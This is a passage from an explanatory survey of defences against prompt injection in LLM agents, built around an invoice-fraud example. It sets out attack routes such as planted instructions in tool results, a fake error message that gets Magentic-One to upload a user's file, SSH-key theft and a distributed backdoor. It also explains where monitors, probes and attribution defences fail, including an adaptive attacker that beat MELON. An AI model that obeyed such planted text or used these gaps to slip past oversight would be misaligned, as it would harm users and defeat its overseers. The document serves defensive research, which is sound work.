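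Copty and colleagues first tested whether the profile helps a model classify requests before the agent acts on them. They generated 887 examples for 35 invented agents and sorted them into legitimate requests, innocent requests outside the agent's role, deliberate misuse and attacks. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found):

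F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model given the raw policies and configuration averaged an F1 of 45% over the four classes, compared with 79% with the extracted profile. About half of the gain came from innocent requests outside the agent's role, where F1 rose from 8% to 76%. The profile is derived entirely from the same documents, so the improvement must come from how it organises them.

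Copty and colleagues then tested monitors on about 10,500 completed AgentDojo runs, using GPT-4o for both the agents and the monitors. The monitors had to pick out the runs in which the attack had fully succeeded. For this test, they changed AlignmentCheck to return a score instead of a yes or no. AUROC in the table is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen other run.

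| Monitor receives | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run only | 65.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% | 84.3% |
| The run and the raw configuration | 68.4% | 91.4% | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| The run and the intent profile | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% | 94.9% |
| AlignmentCheck | 95.9% | 91.2% | 93.5% | 90.9% |

The profile-based monitor ranks runs best as measured by AUROC, which Copty and colleagues treat as the main result because the monitors' scores are not on a common scale. But AlignmentCheck is clearly better at the threshold of 0.5 used for precision, recall and F1. With 2,480 successful attacks among the runs, the precision and recall figures correspond to roughly 735 false alarms for the profile-based monitor and about 100 for AlignmentCheck. An operator would need to tune the threshold on local data to benefit from the profile-based monitor's better ranking.

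The test also provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary work, because only 97 of the runs contained no attack and nearly all the other negative cases were failed attacks. AgentDojo assumes that users are honest, so the test did not show whether the profile could catch requests outside the agent's role, which is where it had helped most in the first test.

Of these methods, the profile is the most likely to work in the invoice example. The profiles in the AgentDojo test included rules on where the values in a tool call may come from. A company could require, for example, that a new supplier account number come from a confirmed phone call and never from an attachment. A monitor that applied this rule would flag the records agent's update at step 5, but not Wednesday's payment.

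This works only because somebody wrote the rule down. If the company also logs its phone calls, a temporal formula can check the rule without a language model's errors. A profile is more useful when the policy is too vague to formalise, such as an instruction to take reasonable care with changes to payment details.

### Training a detector on labelled runs

The monitors so far are general-purpose language models with a prompt. A developer can also train a small model on examples of hijacked and normal runs, which requires a large number of labelled examples. Pinjari and Saint-Germain built AgentDrift for this purpose. Its 12,536 trajectories contain 71,024 steps, and each step has one of their four labels (benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection). The trajectories cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records, and fall into four categories:

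- 4,000 ordinary runs
- 5,536 successful attacks
- 1,500 attacks that the agent resists
- 1,500 hard negatives, which are legitimate runs that look like attacks

Hard negatives are harmless cases that resemble attacks. In one, an employee asks for a summary of an email thread. One of the emails asks the reader to forward a document to an audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 transfer. Both sound like an attack, but the audit address belongs to the employee's own company and the summary goes only to colleagues. Of the hard negatives, 97.3% contain at least one term from a list of 26 suspicious keywords, compared with 71.0% of the real attacks. A detector that flagged any case containing one of these terms would therefore flag a larger share of the hard negatives than of the attacks.

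A single language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote each trajectory in one go, including the agent's thoughts, the tool results and the labels, so no agent ever ran these tasks. The prompt fixed the category and the pattern of labels in advance. A program then discarded any output that used a tool outside the domain's list or put the labels in an impossible order, and kept 79% of the 15,900 candidates. Pinjari and Saint-Germain read 1,200 of the accepted trajectories and found the labels 99.6% correct. Earlier hand-checking had found that fewer than one in ten attacks had correct labels under a looser first draft of the prompts.

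To test how well a crude detector could do, a logistic regression was trained on six features of each run, including the number of steps, recipients outside the user's organisation and suspicious keywords, but not the order of events. It detected 55.4% of the attacks overall and 88.0% of full hijacks, in which every step after the poisoned one serves the attacker. It detected only 8.2% of partial hijacks and 23.1% of delayed executions, in which one or two bad steps among normal ones barely change the totals.

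### DriftNet

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a detector that does take the order of events into account. It processes a run as follows:

1. It writes each step as a line of text containing the tool, the agent's thought, the arguments and the result. An existing sentence encoder turns the line into 768 numbers that represent its meaning.
2. It adds four numbers about the email addresses and web links in the arguments, which mainly record whether they point outside the user's known contacts and organisation.
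3. A transformer, the type of network that language models also use, combines the information from all the steps. The representation of each step can draw on what came before it and what came after.
4. One output gives the probability that an attack succeeded. Another gives each step one of the four labels.

Training adjusts only the transformer and its outputs, which together have about 1.85 million parameters, very few by current standards. It minimises the sum of the errors on the two outputs. Failed injections make up only 2.1% of the steps, so training weights an error on one of them about 35 times as heavily as an error on a benign step.

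The crude detector's published figures come from a division of the data in which nearly every type of task appears in both the training and the test set. For DriftNet, Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a stricter division with no shared task templates, and retrained the crude detector on it. Only the last two columns of this table are a fair comparison:

| | Crude detector, original split | Crude detector, stricter split | DriftNet, stricter split |
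|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks found | 55.4% | 57.9% | 98.5% |
| Full hijacks found | 88.0% | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijacks found | 8.2% | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed executions found | 23.1% | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Ordinary runs flagged | 10.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Resisted attacks flagged | 18.7% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard negatives flagged | 11.6% | 8.3% | 2.9% |

DriftNet had an F1 of 0.983 on 1,722 test runs and identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacks. An operator could use the injection point to decide which document to distrust and which actions to reverse. DriftNet raised 6 false alarms in 204 hard-negative runs, which is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

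The monitor made 26 errors and was confident about most of them. It gave 11 of the 12 attacks it missed a probability below 0.12, and 12 of the 14 false alarms a probability above 0.99, so moving the threshold would fix very little. In nine of the misses, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, so some of these errors may come from faults in the data.

DriftNet also needs the later steps, because only they distinguish an injection point from a failed injection. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested it on finished logs, and used that way it would report on the invoice after it had been paid. They suggest running it on a log as it grows, but have not measured how well that works.

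### Shortcuts in the data

A detector that scores 0.983 on synthetic data may have learned to recognise attacks, or it may have learned patterns left by the program that generated them. AgentDrift contains several such patterns, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured and reported openly.

The worst problem is an accident of how the data was generated. Each trajectory has an invented user with an employer and contacts. Parallel jobs wrote the different categories and often drew on separate pools of people, so in four of the five domains most users appear in only one category. A program that looks up the user in the training set and guesses that user's most common category separates attacks from everything else with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common answer. The lookup does about as well on the stricter split. DriftNet's sentence encoder receives the names,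 so DriftNet could use the same shortcut.

Identity is probably not the main explanation for DriftNet's score, though. In the email domain, all categories share the same users, and the lookup does worse than always guessing the more common answer. DriftNet still reached an F1 of 0.990 there, slightly above its overall result.

The position of the poison is also predictable. It is at step 3 in 2,850 of the 3,136 full hijacks, and at step 2 in all but three of the partial hijacks and delayed executions. Someone who knew only an attack's pattern could guess the injection point correctly about 95% of the time, which makes DriftNet's 98.7% less impressive. The wording is repetitive too. Nearly 29% of the poisoned results name the same fictitious web domain, and about three quarters of the hard negatives mention $5,000.

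Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing names with placeholders, or ensuring that no invented user appears in both the training and test sets. They have not yet reported DriftNet's results with either control, or on trajectories from real agents or another generator. Results on fixed test sets also overstate how well any of these monitors would perform against attackers who adapt.

### When the judge is fooled

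Pinjari and Saint-Germain also had the Llama model that wrote the trajectories judge each one against a checklist for its category. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives. The reason given was typically that they contained suspicious content and should be labeled malicious, although every step was legitimate. The model also reported that labels were in the wrong order when a program had verified that the order was correct. Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that the model was measuring how suspicious a text looked.

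That failure rate does not directly apply to AlignmentCheck or Task Shield. The reviewer was checking the quality of a dataset, and AlignmentCheck, with a different model and prompt, reached 95.9% precision on AgentDojo. But the AgentDojo test included only 97 attack-free runs, so it was unlikely to expose this weakness. Before relying on a model as judge, a company should test it on its own legitimate but odd-looking documents. Such a judge would also make the opposite mistake with the invoice, passing a polite notice that contains the attacker's account number, yet it might flag a genuine supplier's urgent request to use its new account.

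One of the six goals that Pinjari and Saint-Germain gave AgentDrift's attack generator was to use a false fact to send the agent down a valid but wrong path. DriftNet found all 107 attacks of this type in its test set, but the generator's attacks often didn't follow the goal. In half of all attacks of this type, a hijacked step sends something to an outside email address, which is close to the 57% for attacks meant to steal data. Many of them are therefore ordinary forwarding attacks, and detecting them is little evidence that DriftNet would detect a changed account number.

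The invoice run sends nothing to an outside email address or website, so DriftNet's four extra numbers would not indicate an attack. About a third of the attacks in AgentDrift also lack this sign, and DriftNet finds most of them from the text. But a run with a genuine change of bank could contain the same text except for the digits of the account number, so DriftNet would have no basis for scoring the two runs differently.

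## Can a monitor tell whether the poisoned content caused the action?

The same payment can be legitimate or hijacked, depending on what led the agent to make it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but leaves out her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool, so the transfer depends on what the tool returns. If the tool's result contains a planted instruction to pay Mallory instead and the agent follows it, that transfer also depends on what the tool returned, but the user chose only Alice as the recipient.

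A monitor can't tell from the log of one run whether outside text influenced an action, because influence is a hyperproperty, which is defined over sets of runs. It can instead repeat a step under changed conditions, read the model's internal state, or track each piece of data from its source.

### Repeating a step without the user's task

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action hardly depends on the user's task. Let *T* be the task, *A* the agent's past actions, *O* the tool results so far and *a* the next action:

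- Hijacked: P(*a* | *T*, *A*, *O*) ≈ P(*a* | *O*)
- Normal: P(*a* | *T*, *A*, *O*) ≫ P(*a* | *O*)

MELON tests for this each time the agent proposes a tool call:

1. It puts all the tool results so far into one text and gives this to the same model with a neutral request in place of the user's task. The request is, for example, to summarise the text and carry out any instructions in it.
2. It saves whatever tool calls the model proposes in this masked run.
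3. It compares the agent's real call with all the saved ones. If any pair is similar enough, it stops the agent before the call goes out.

MELON saves the masked run's calls because a hijacked agent may do some of the user's work first, while the masked run follows the attacker's instruction immediately. If the agent ignores the instruction, the masked run may still follow it, but MELON raises no alarm because no real call matches. MELON is therefore less likely than a text scanner to interrupt an agent over a failed attack.

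On 629 AgentDojo attacks against GPT-4o, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.2%, and from 51.0% to 1.0% for the strongest attack. The second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls, though it can happen in parallel with the first. When there was no attack, the agent completed 68.0% of its tasks with MELON, compared with 80.4% without it.

MELON raised nine false alarms in 97 attack-free runs (9.3%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks, not mistakes. Task Shield accepts such lists, and a company whose agents are meant to process incoming documents would probably prefer that approach.

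Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In 48 of them, the attacker needed only a text reply, such as one persuading the user to buy something expensive, and MELON missed these because it checks only tool calls. In another ten, the agent reused information it already had in the real run but made a call to fetch it again in the masked run, so the calls did not match.

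The paper's subtitle calls the defence provable. This refers to an extended version that uses *n* different neutral requests and averages the results. If μ is the average similarity between real and masked actions during attacks, and θ is the alarm threshold, the chance of missing an attack is at most

exp( −2*n*(μ − θ)² )

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and *n* = 100, the bound is about 0.03%, but this requires 100 masked runs per step. The bound also requires μ to stay above θ, which an attacker can try to prevent by writing text that works only in combination with the user's task. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested MELON in its recommended configuration against an automated attacker that knew the defence and could make 200 attempts per case. The attacker succeeded in 82.0% of 61 cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

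In the invoice example, the payment agent's task on Wednesday is to pay the invoices due. In the masked run, the model receives the list of invoices and the supplier's record, and would probably summarise them without proposing a payment. MELON would then find no match with the original run, and the fraud would go through. If the model treated an invoice's "please pay" as an instruction, MELON would raise an alarm, but it would also raise one for every legitimate invoice.

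### Repeating a step with weaker outside text

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues propose, keeps the user's task and changes what the agent has read. They would ideally measure how much a tool call *c* owes to the steering power of outside text:

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability of the call given everything the agent has read, and *p*₀(*c*) is its probability if the outside text still supplied facts but could no longer steer the agent. A large difference suggests that the text drove the call. Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call happens again:

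1. A language model rewrites each tool result. It turns code-like structures into prose and commands into reports, so that "forward this to the auditor" becomes a statement that the text asks for forwarding. A stronger setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for an action.
2. The agent's model receives the user's task, the agent's actual past actions and the rewritten results, and proposes the next call again. Keeping the past actions fixed stops the two runs from diverging for innocent reasons.
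3. If the second run contains an identical call, the real call goes ahead. If it uses the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the real call fits the user's task. If it doesn't use the tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to return to its task.

The real run keeps the original text, because rewriting can lose details that the agent needs for its arguments.

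None of the 882 AgentDojo attacks in the main comparison succeeded against AttriGuard on either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The automated attacker that had broken MELON succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. All of its successful attacks made the agent visit the same website. The attacker had reduced its text to a hint that more information was available there, so visiting the site seemed a sensible part of the user's task.

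He and colleagues report how many tasks the agent completed instead of a false-alarm rate. AttriGuard reduced task completion only slightly overall, but Llama completed roughly 20% fewer travel tasks, some of which needed up to 18 tool calls. AttriGuard tests every call, so a long task gives it more chances to block a legitimate one.

They also left out cases in which the user lets outside content fully determine the action the attacker wants, and the invoice comes close to this. On Wednesday, AttriGuard would rewrite the supplier's record as a plain sentence giving the account number. The second run would have the same task and account number, so it would propose the same payment, and AttriGuard would allow it as an exact match without review. The rewriting preserves facts on purpose because the agent can't pay anyone without an account number. He and colleagues acknowledge that causal attribution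 alone cannot verify whether such content is authentic.

### A cause can be legitimate

A monitor could instead delete the false paragraph from Monday's PDF and replay everything up to the payment. The agent would then pay the old account, which would show that the paragraph caused the payment to the new one. But deleting a genuine notice of a change of bank would also send the money to the old account, so the test can show what caused a payment but not whether it was authorised.

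Ahad and colleagues measured how often this matters for a signal modelled on CausalArmor, another defence. The signal measures how much the user's request and each piece of outside text support the proposed action, by removing each in turn. An action that relies more on outside text than on the user's request looks more like an attack.

In 24 test cases, the user authorised an action and either supplied a required value, such as Alice's account number, or left the agent to get it from a legitimate tool. The action and the value were the same in both versions. Getting the value from the tool instead of the user made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 points when Llama computed the score and 1.01 when Gemma did. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one changed the score by only 0.53 and 0.46 points. Thresholds that flagged none of the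 harmless cases caught 25.0% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard on matched calls. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised calls and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, but the sample was small enough that the difference could be chance. AttriGuard's reviewing model blocked a larger share of the unauthorised calls it reviewed. However, 57.5% of unauthorised calls never reached it because they matched the second run exactly, compared with 29.2% of authorised calls.

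AttriGuard did better in live runs on 14 tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 2 of 70 runs, compared with 17 of 70 without AttriGuard. The agent went on to do what the user wanted 12 of the 13 times AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, but none of the 9 times it blocked an authorised one.

The matched cases were constructed, so they don't show how common the problem is in practice. But they have the same structure as the invoice case, where the company wants a number in a database to determine who gets paid.

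### Reading the model's activations

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these could reveal when outside text had changed the model's task. Their method, TaskTracker, compares the activations before and after the model takes in the text. If *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the two sets of activations, the detector computes a score

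*s* = *w* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀) + *b*

and raises an alarm when *s* is high. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on examples. Researchers call such a detector a linear probe. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, the TaskTracker collection has more than 500,000 texts labelled clean or poisoned. Copty and colleagues report that the probes generalised to attacks they had not been trained on.

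Later work has extended the idea to agents. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite a 2026 study by Dong, Liu and colleagues in which linear probes predicted, before the model wrote anything, whether it had been exposed to an injection, with an AUROC above 0.90 on eight models. Detecting exposure doesn't establish that the injection caused the action, because good models resist most injections. BASIS, another 2026 method, tries to separate the inputs that a model would resist from those that would succeed, and refuses only the second kind. AttnLocate examines the model's attention to find the passage that drives a tool call.

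A linear probe adds almost no computation, because it reads activations the model already calculates. But the operator needs access to those activations, which usually means running an open model, since companies that sell access to closed models generally don't expose them.

High scores for probes can also be misleading. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that processes both text and images, as it worked through recorded web tasks. Some screenshots had a banner with a malicious instruction. The probe separated these from clean steps with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.998. They then gave the same probe three other banners in the same place:

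| Banner | Compared with clean steps | Malicious banner compared with this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled letters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

A score of 0.5 is chance level, so the probe could not distinguish the malicious instruction from gibberish. It did somewhat better against harmless instructions, so it may have learned something about meaning, but it seems mostly to have learned to recognise a banner with writing on it.

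Injections in the page's text or in tool results were harder to detect, with AUCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of them would also have flagged roughly 75% to 84% of the clean steps. A simple classifier given four facts about each step, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, scored a perfect 1.000. Its score shows that a detector could pass the test without detecting anything malicious. The classifier would be useless in practice because there would be no clean version to compare with.

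The study covers one model and only 20 test runs, so it doesn't show that all probes have this flaw. But a probe with a near-perfect score needs the same kind of control before anyone relies on it. The invoice would be a hard case even for a sound probe. On Monday the false notice leaves the intake agent's task unchanged, so a probe that detects changed tasks has little to detect, and on Wednesday the payment agent reads only an account number.

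### Labelling data by source

Information-flow tracking sets rules in advance for what outside data may influence. In a simple version, every value carries a label for how far the system trusts its source. When a program combines two values, the result takes the less trusted label:

label( *f*(*x*, *y*) ) = the less trusted of label(*x*) and label(*y*)

Each tool then has a rule for which labels it accepts. The payment tool might require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted amount.

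CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, uses the user's request to set the sequence of steps and the permitted paths for data before the agent reads any outside content, so untrusted data can never change those steps. Fides, a related design, tracks labels on data for its integrity (whether an outsider could have tampered with it) and confidentiality (who may receive it).

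He et al. distinguish attacks that need an extra tool from those that only change the arguments of a tool the task already uses. Keeping the sequence of steps fixed stops the first kind, but stopping the second requires controlling where the arguments come from.

They also compared CaMeL with MELON, AttriGuard and IPIGuard, which fixes a plan of tool calls but lets the agent read freely. Each cell in this table gives the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash and then Llama 3.3 70B:

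| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks (average) | Seconds per task under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% / 59.8% | 16.9% / 15.5% | 11 / 14 |
| MELON | 54.4% / 54.4% | 0.3% / 10.5% | 17 / 29 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% / 54.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 32 / 41 |
| IPIGuard | 73.9% / 57.6% | 3.4% / 2.2% | 103 / 52 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% / 37.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 165 / 105 |

These are the AttriGuard team's own measurements, excluding the delegation cases. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks and was the slowest. Its false alarms are legitimate tasks that the agent cannot do. It also demands the most from the developer, because a system like CaMeL requires a different agent. MELON and AttriGuard can use a closed model as it is, provided the operator can intercept each tool call and run the model a second time.

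CaMeL's fixed plan would let the invoice payment through, as DRIFT's would. The labels could stop it, if they last from Monday to Wednesday:

| Step | Memory saves labels | Memory saves values only |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Intake agent reads the PDF | New number is untrusted | New number is untrusted |
| 5. Records agent overwrites the account | Number and label go into the record | Only the number goes into the record |
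| 7. Payment agent reads the record | Number is still untrusted | Number counts as trusted company data |
| 8. Payment agent tries to pay | System holds the payment | Payment goes through |

An ordinary database has no field for such a label unless someone adds one. The message from the intake agent to the records agent must also include the label. If it is lost at either point, the system on Wednesday has no basis for treating the number differently from one a clerk typed in years ago. The logs in AgentDrift also lack this label. They store legitimate and planted text as strings in the same field, so a monitor that reads them afterwards cannot tell the two apart by source.

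Even a label that survives doesn't show that the account number is false, so after a genuine change of bank, the system would still hold the payment until someone had phoned the supplier and marked the number as trusted. The label must also apply only to the account number. If one untrusted field made the whole supplier record untrusted, a new contact name from an email would stop every payment to that supplier.

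## What changes when agents pass work to one another?

A label marking the account number as untrusted can get lost whenever one agent passes the number to another. The last agent in a chain receives the results of earlier work but usually little of its history. A monitor that covers several agents has to reconstruct that history or find some other sign that one of them is serving an attacker.

### How poisoned content travels

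Poisoned content spreads most simply through a message, when one agent reads it and repeats it to another, as the intake agent does with the new account number. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this handoff splits up work that a single agent could check for itself. One agent works out the arguments for a tool call, and another makes the call without the context to judge whether those arguments are right.

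Poisoned content can also turn into a delegated task. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Magentic-One, a general-purpose Microsoft system in which an orchestrator assigns work to agents that handle files, web pages and code. A user asked the system to open a text file and process the contents. The file contained a fake error message saying that it could only be read by running it as a Python script. The orchestrator told the agent that executes code to run the script, which uploaded a file from the user's home directory to a remote server. The executing agent is supposed to follow the orchestrator's instructions, so the instruction in the file gained the orchestrator's authority when it was passed on.

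Agents with shared memory can pass information without sending a message, because one can write an entry that another reads days later. Magentic-One's agents share a ledger of facts and plans. He, Wu and colleagues note that a misleading entry in such a ledger can distort later decisions without causing an immediate anomaly.

Poisoned content is harder to trace once an agent has summarised it. Suppose the PDF says "We have moved to a new bank, please use the account below from now on". The intake agent might shorten this to "Supplier's new account: *N*". The summary no longer shows that this was a claim in an attachment, and a search for the original wording would find nothing.

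*MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a shared memory that records origins separately from the text. If a poisoned document *R*₁ leads to a memory *M*₁, and an agent summarises that as *M*₂, the system stores the path

*M*₂ → *M*₁ → *R*₁

When another agent wants to use *M*₂ to justify a high-risk action, the system follows the path back to *R*₁ and lowers its trust in both memories. Rewording does not break the path, but the path only identifies the source. The system needs a separate reason to distrust *R*₁, and it may not have one because the invoice came from a regular supplier.

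### Why every agent can pass its own check

Monitors such as Task Shield compare an agent's action with its assignment. This works when the assignment comes from the user, but in a multi-agent system it may come from another agent. Let *T*₁ be the user's task and *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on the assignments that agents write for one another. A separate monitor for each agent can confirm that the third agent's action serves *T*₃, but the user needs it to serve *T*₁. If poison entered while an agent was writing *T*₂, the later monitors check actions against poisoned assignments.

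In the invoice case, all three agents do what their assignments require:

| Agent | Assignment | Who wrote it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Extract payment data from invoices | The company | Passes on *N* |
| Records | Store these supplier details | The intake agent | Saves *N* |
| Payment | Pay due invoices to the account on file | The company | Pays *N* |

The payment agent's assignment is genuine, but the "account on file" is whatever the records agent last saved.

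*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with an instruction planted in an outside email. A planning agent asks a data agent to fetch employees' addresses from a staff database, then asks another agent to email those employees. Companies have ordinary reasons to do both, and each internal email looks legitimate on its own. A monitor can recognize the phishing campaign only by linking these emails to the outside email that started it.

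### Graphs of agents and messages

SentinelAgent is a monitoring agent, itself built on language models, that makes these links by arranging a run as a graph. The nodes are agents and tools, and the edges are messages and tool calls. It first uses the system's configuration to work out which interactions are possible, then adds the actual ones as they happen. It checks three things:

- **Nodes:** whether each agent or tool behaves as its role or description requires.
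- **Edges:** whether a message or call contains planted instructions or changes a task without authorisation. LlamaFirewall does part of this check.
- **Paths:** whether a chain of steps matches a known attack route, even if every step looked harmless.

A language model drafts a list of attack routes from the configuration, and security experts correct it. When a run matches one of these routes, SentinelAgent repeats the node and edge checks along that route with stricter settings. If the repeated checks still find nothing wrong, SentinelAgent refers the case to a person.

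He, Wu and colleagues tested SentinelAgent on Magentic-One and on an email assistant whose agents classify, summarise and answer messages. In one attack on the assistant, an email asked it to reply and to forward the message to another address, and the answering agent forwarded it. SentinelAgent detected the attack from the instructions in the email and the unauthorised recipient. The route alone was not enough to reveal the attack, because the email passed from the inbox to the classifier, the answering agent and the outgoing mail, as it would for a normal automatic reply.

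The invoice also takes a normal route, and its messages contain no suspicious instructions. The company could list "attachment, then supplier record, then payment" as an attack route, but every genuine change of bank details would match it too. SentinelAgent would find nothing else wrong with these changes and would refer each one to a person. That may be acceptable for bank details, which change rarely, but checking more common routes this way would take a lot of staff time. The two case studies include no detection or false-alarm rates.

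### Adding the operating system's records

An agent's log may show only that it ran a script. The operating system can record which files the script opened and which network addresses it contacted. Wei, Shen and colleagues, in *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, describe MAScope, which joins the two kinds of records into one graph. It matches entries by time and by shared identifiers such as file paths and process numbers, then applies three checks:

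- **User intent:** whether the actions still fit the user's original instruction.
- **Confidentiality:** whether sensitive data, such as a private key, reaches an unauthorised destination.
- **Role:** whether each agent stays within its designated responsibilities.

The intent check compares the whole workflow with *T*₁, so an assignment that another agent has distorted doesn't become the standard.

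In the one case that Wei and colleagues present, a web agent downloads a configuration document, a code agent uses it to update a script, and a third agent runs the script. The document causes the code agent to add lines that read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, and send it to an outside server. MAScope raises an intent alarm because the request had nothing to do with the key, and a confidentiality alarm because the key left the system. A monitor that read only the agents' messages could miss both facts.

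Cai and colleagues measured the performance of AScope, a later system that shares two authors and much of its design with MAScope. AScope ranks chains of events so that a language model has to review only the most suspicious ones. The score of a chain that ends at time *t*ₘ is

Score = Σᵢ γ^(*t*ₘ − *t*ᵢ) · *w*(*e*ᵢ)

The weight *w*(*e*ᵢ) of an event is higher if it involves sensitive data, a critical operation or an untrusted destination. The constant γ is above 0 and at most 1, and any value below 1 makes older events count less.

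On ten multi-agent scenarios the team built, AScope had an F1 of 85.3% for identifying the nodes involved in an attack and 66.7% for identifying complete attack paths. Ten scenarios are too few for precise estimates, but the gap suggests AScope often finds part of an attack without reconstructing all of it.

The time weighting could hide slow attacks. If γ were 0.9 per hour, Monday's events would retain about 0.6% of their weight by Wednesday. An operator can avoid this by setting γ to 1, but the other checks would still find little in the invoice case, because no secret leaves the company, the agents keep to their roles, and the user asked for due invoices to be paid.

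### Comparing each agent's activations with normal ones

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that stealthy attacks may leave little trace in the messages between agents. It also criticises graph detectors that assume agents work in synchronised rounds. Many real agents work whenever a task arrives, like the payment agent, which acts two days after the other two.

Their system, AcMAS, reads each agent's activations, as linear probes do. It scales the activations from normal runs to equal length and averages them into a reference vector μ. For an agent with activations *h*, it then calculates

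δ = 1 − cos(*h*, μ)

δ is close to 0 when the agent's activations point in the same direction as the reference. AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above a threshold, which was 0.12 in the experiments. About 50 normal runs were enough to build a good reference.

Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on five datasets, with attacks that used planted text in questions, misleading tool results and poisoned memories. Its average F1 was 0.94 when agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when they worked independently, and it flagged 4% to 7% of the normal cases. G-Safeguard, a detector trained on graphs of messages between agents, averaged 0.71 when agents worked in rounds and 0.43 when they worked independently. In the independent setting, it also flagged 45% to 50% of the normal cases. The paper's abstract gives slightly different averages for graph-based methods, 0.72 and 0.38.

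Like a linear probe, AcMAS needs access to the model's activations. Its accuracy falls in a new domain until the operator adds normal runs from that domain to the reference. Xu and colleagues leave open how well it would withstand an attacker who gradually shifts what counts as normal.

A large distance from the reference shows that an agent's activations are unusual, but the cause may be harmless. One probe reacted to any banner with writing on it, which is a reason to test AcMAS on harmless but odd documents. With the invoice, AcMAS seems more likely to miss the attack than to raise a false alarm, because the payment agent reads an ordinary supplier record and nothing obvious would make its activations unusual.

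### Trust scores that change over time

A monitor can also keep a trust score for each agent across many interactions. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to detect sleeper agents, which behave normally until a particular trigger makes them act maliciously. A small language model first screens each instruction that one agent sends another. If the model isn't confident that the instruction is harmless, a jury of other agents votes on it. Each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score and stated confidence.

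The verdict changes the trust score of the agent under review. DynaTrust keeps two running totals, α for safe actions and β for unsafe ones:

trust = α / (α + β)

An unsafe action adds much more to β than a safe one adds to α, so an agent's trust score falls faster than it rises. When the score drops below 0.3, DynaTrust isolates the agent and replaces it with a clean copy.

The delay depends on the agent's record. In an invented example, a safe action adds 1 to α and an unsafe one adds 10 to β. An agent with 10 safe actions scores below 0.3 after its third unsafe action, because 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25. An agent with 100 safe actions needs 24 unsafe ones. An attacker can therefore lengthen the delay by having the agent behave well first, unless the penalty is very large or the operator limits how much old evidence counts.

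Li, Hu and colleagues tested DynaTrust over 100 turns with 20 attacks. The compromised agent's trust score fell visibly at turns 7 and 34, but DynaTrust didn't isolate the agent until turn 69. It can block an instruction without isolating the sender, so it may still have stopped attacks before then.

The more general tests covered four multi-agent frameworks and five language models, with programming tasks and occasional malicious requests:

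| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate after one failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

The figures for attacks blocked exclude requests that the models refused on their own. Tolerating isolated failures lowered DynaTrust's share of attacks blocked by 2.4 percentage points but preserved far more ordinary work. This trade-off makes sense if the agent is compromised and keeps attacking. But the records agent makes one bad update among perhaps thousands of good ones, and a jury with no phone record would probably judge even that update safe. A single rare action is similarly hard to catch with statistical monitoring across a whole population of agents.

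### A backdoor spread across several agents

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the agents need not misbehave. A manager agent divides a task among three others, which use tools that the attacker controls. The tools return correct results but append encrypted fragments of a program, four in total. The agents treat the fragments as noise and continue working. After the run, another component that the attacker controls collects the fragments from the agents' memories, decrypts them and runs the program.

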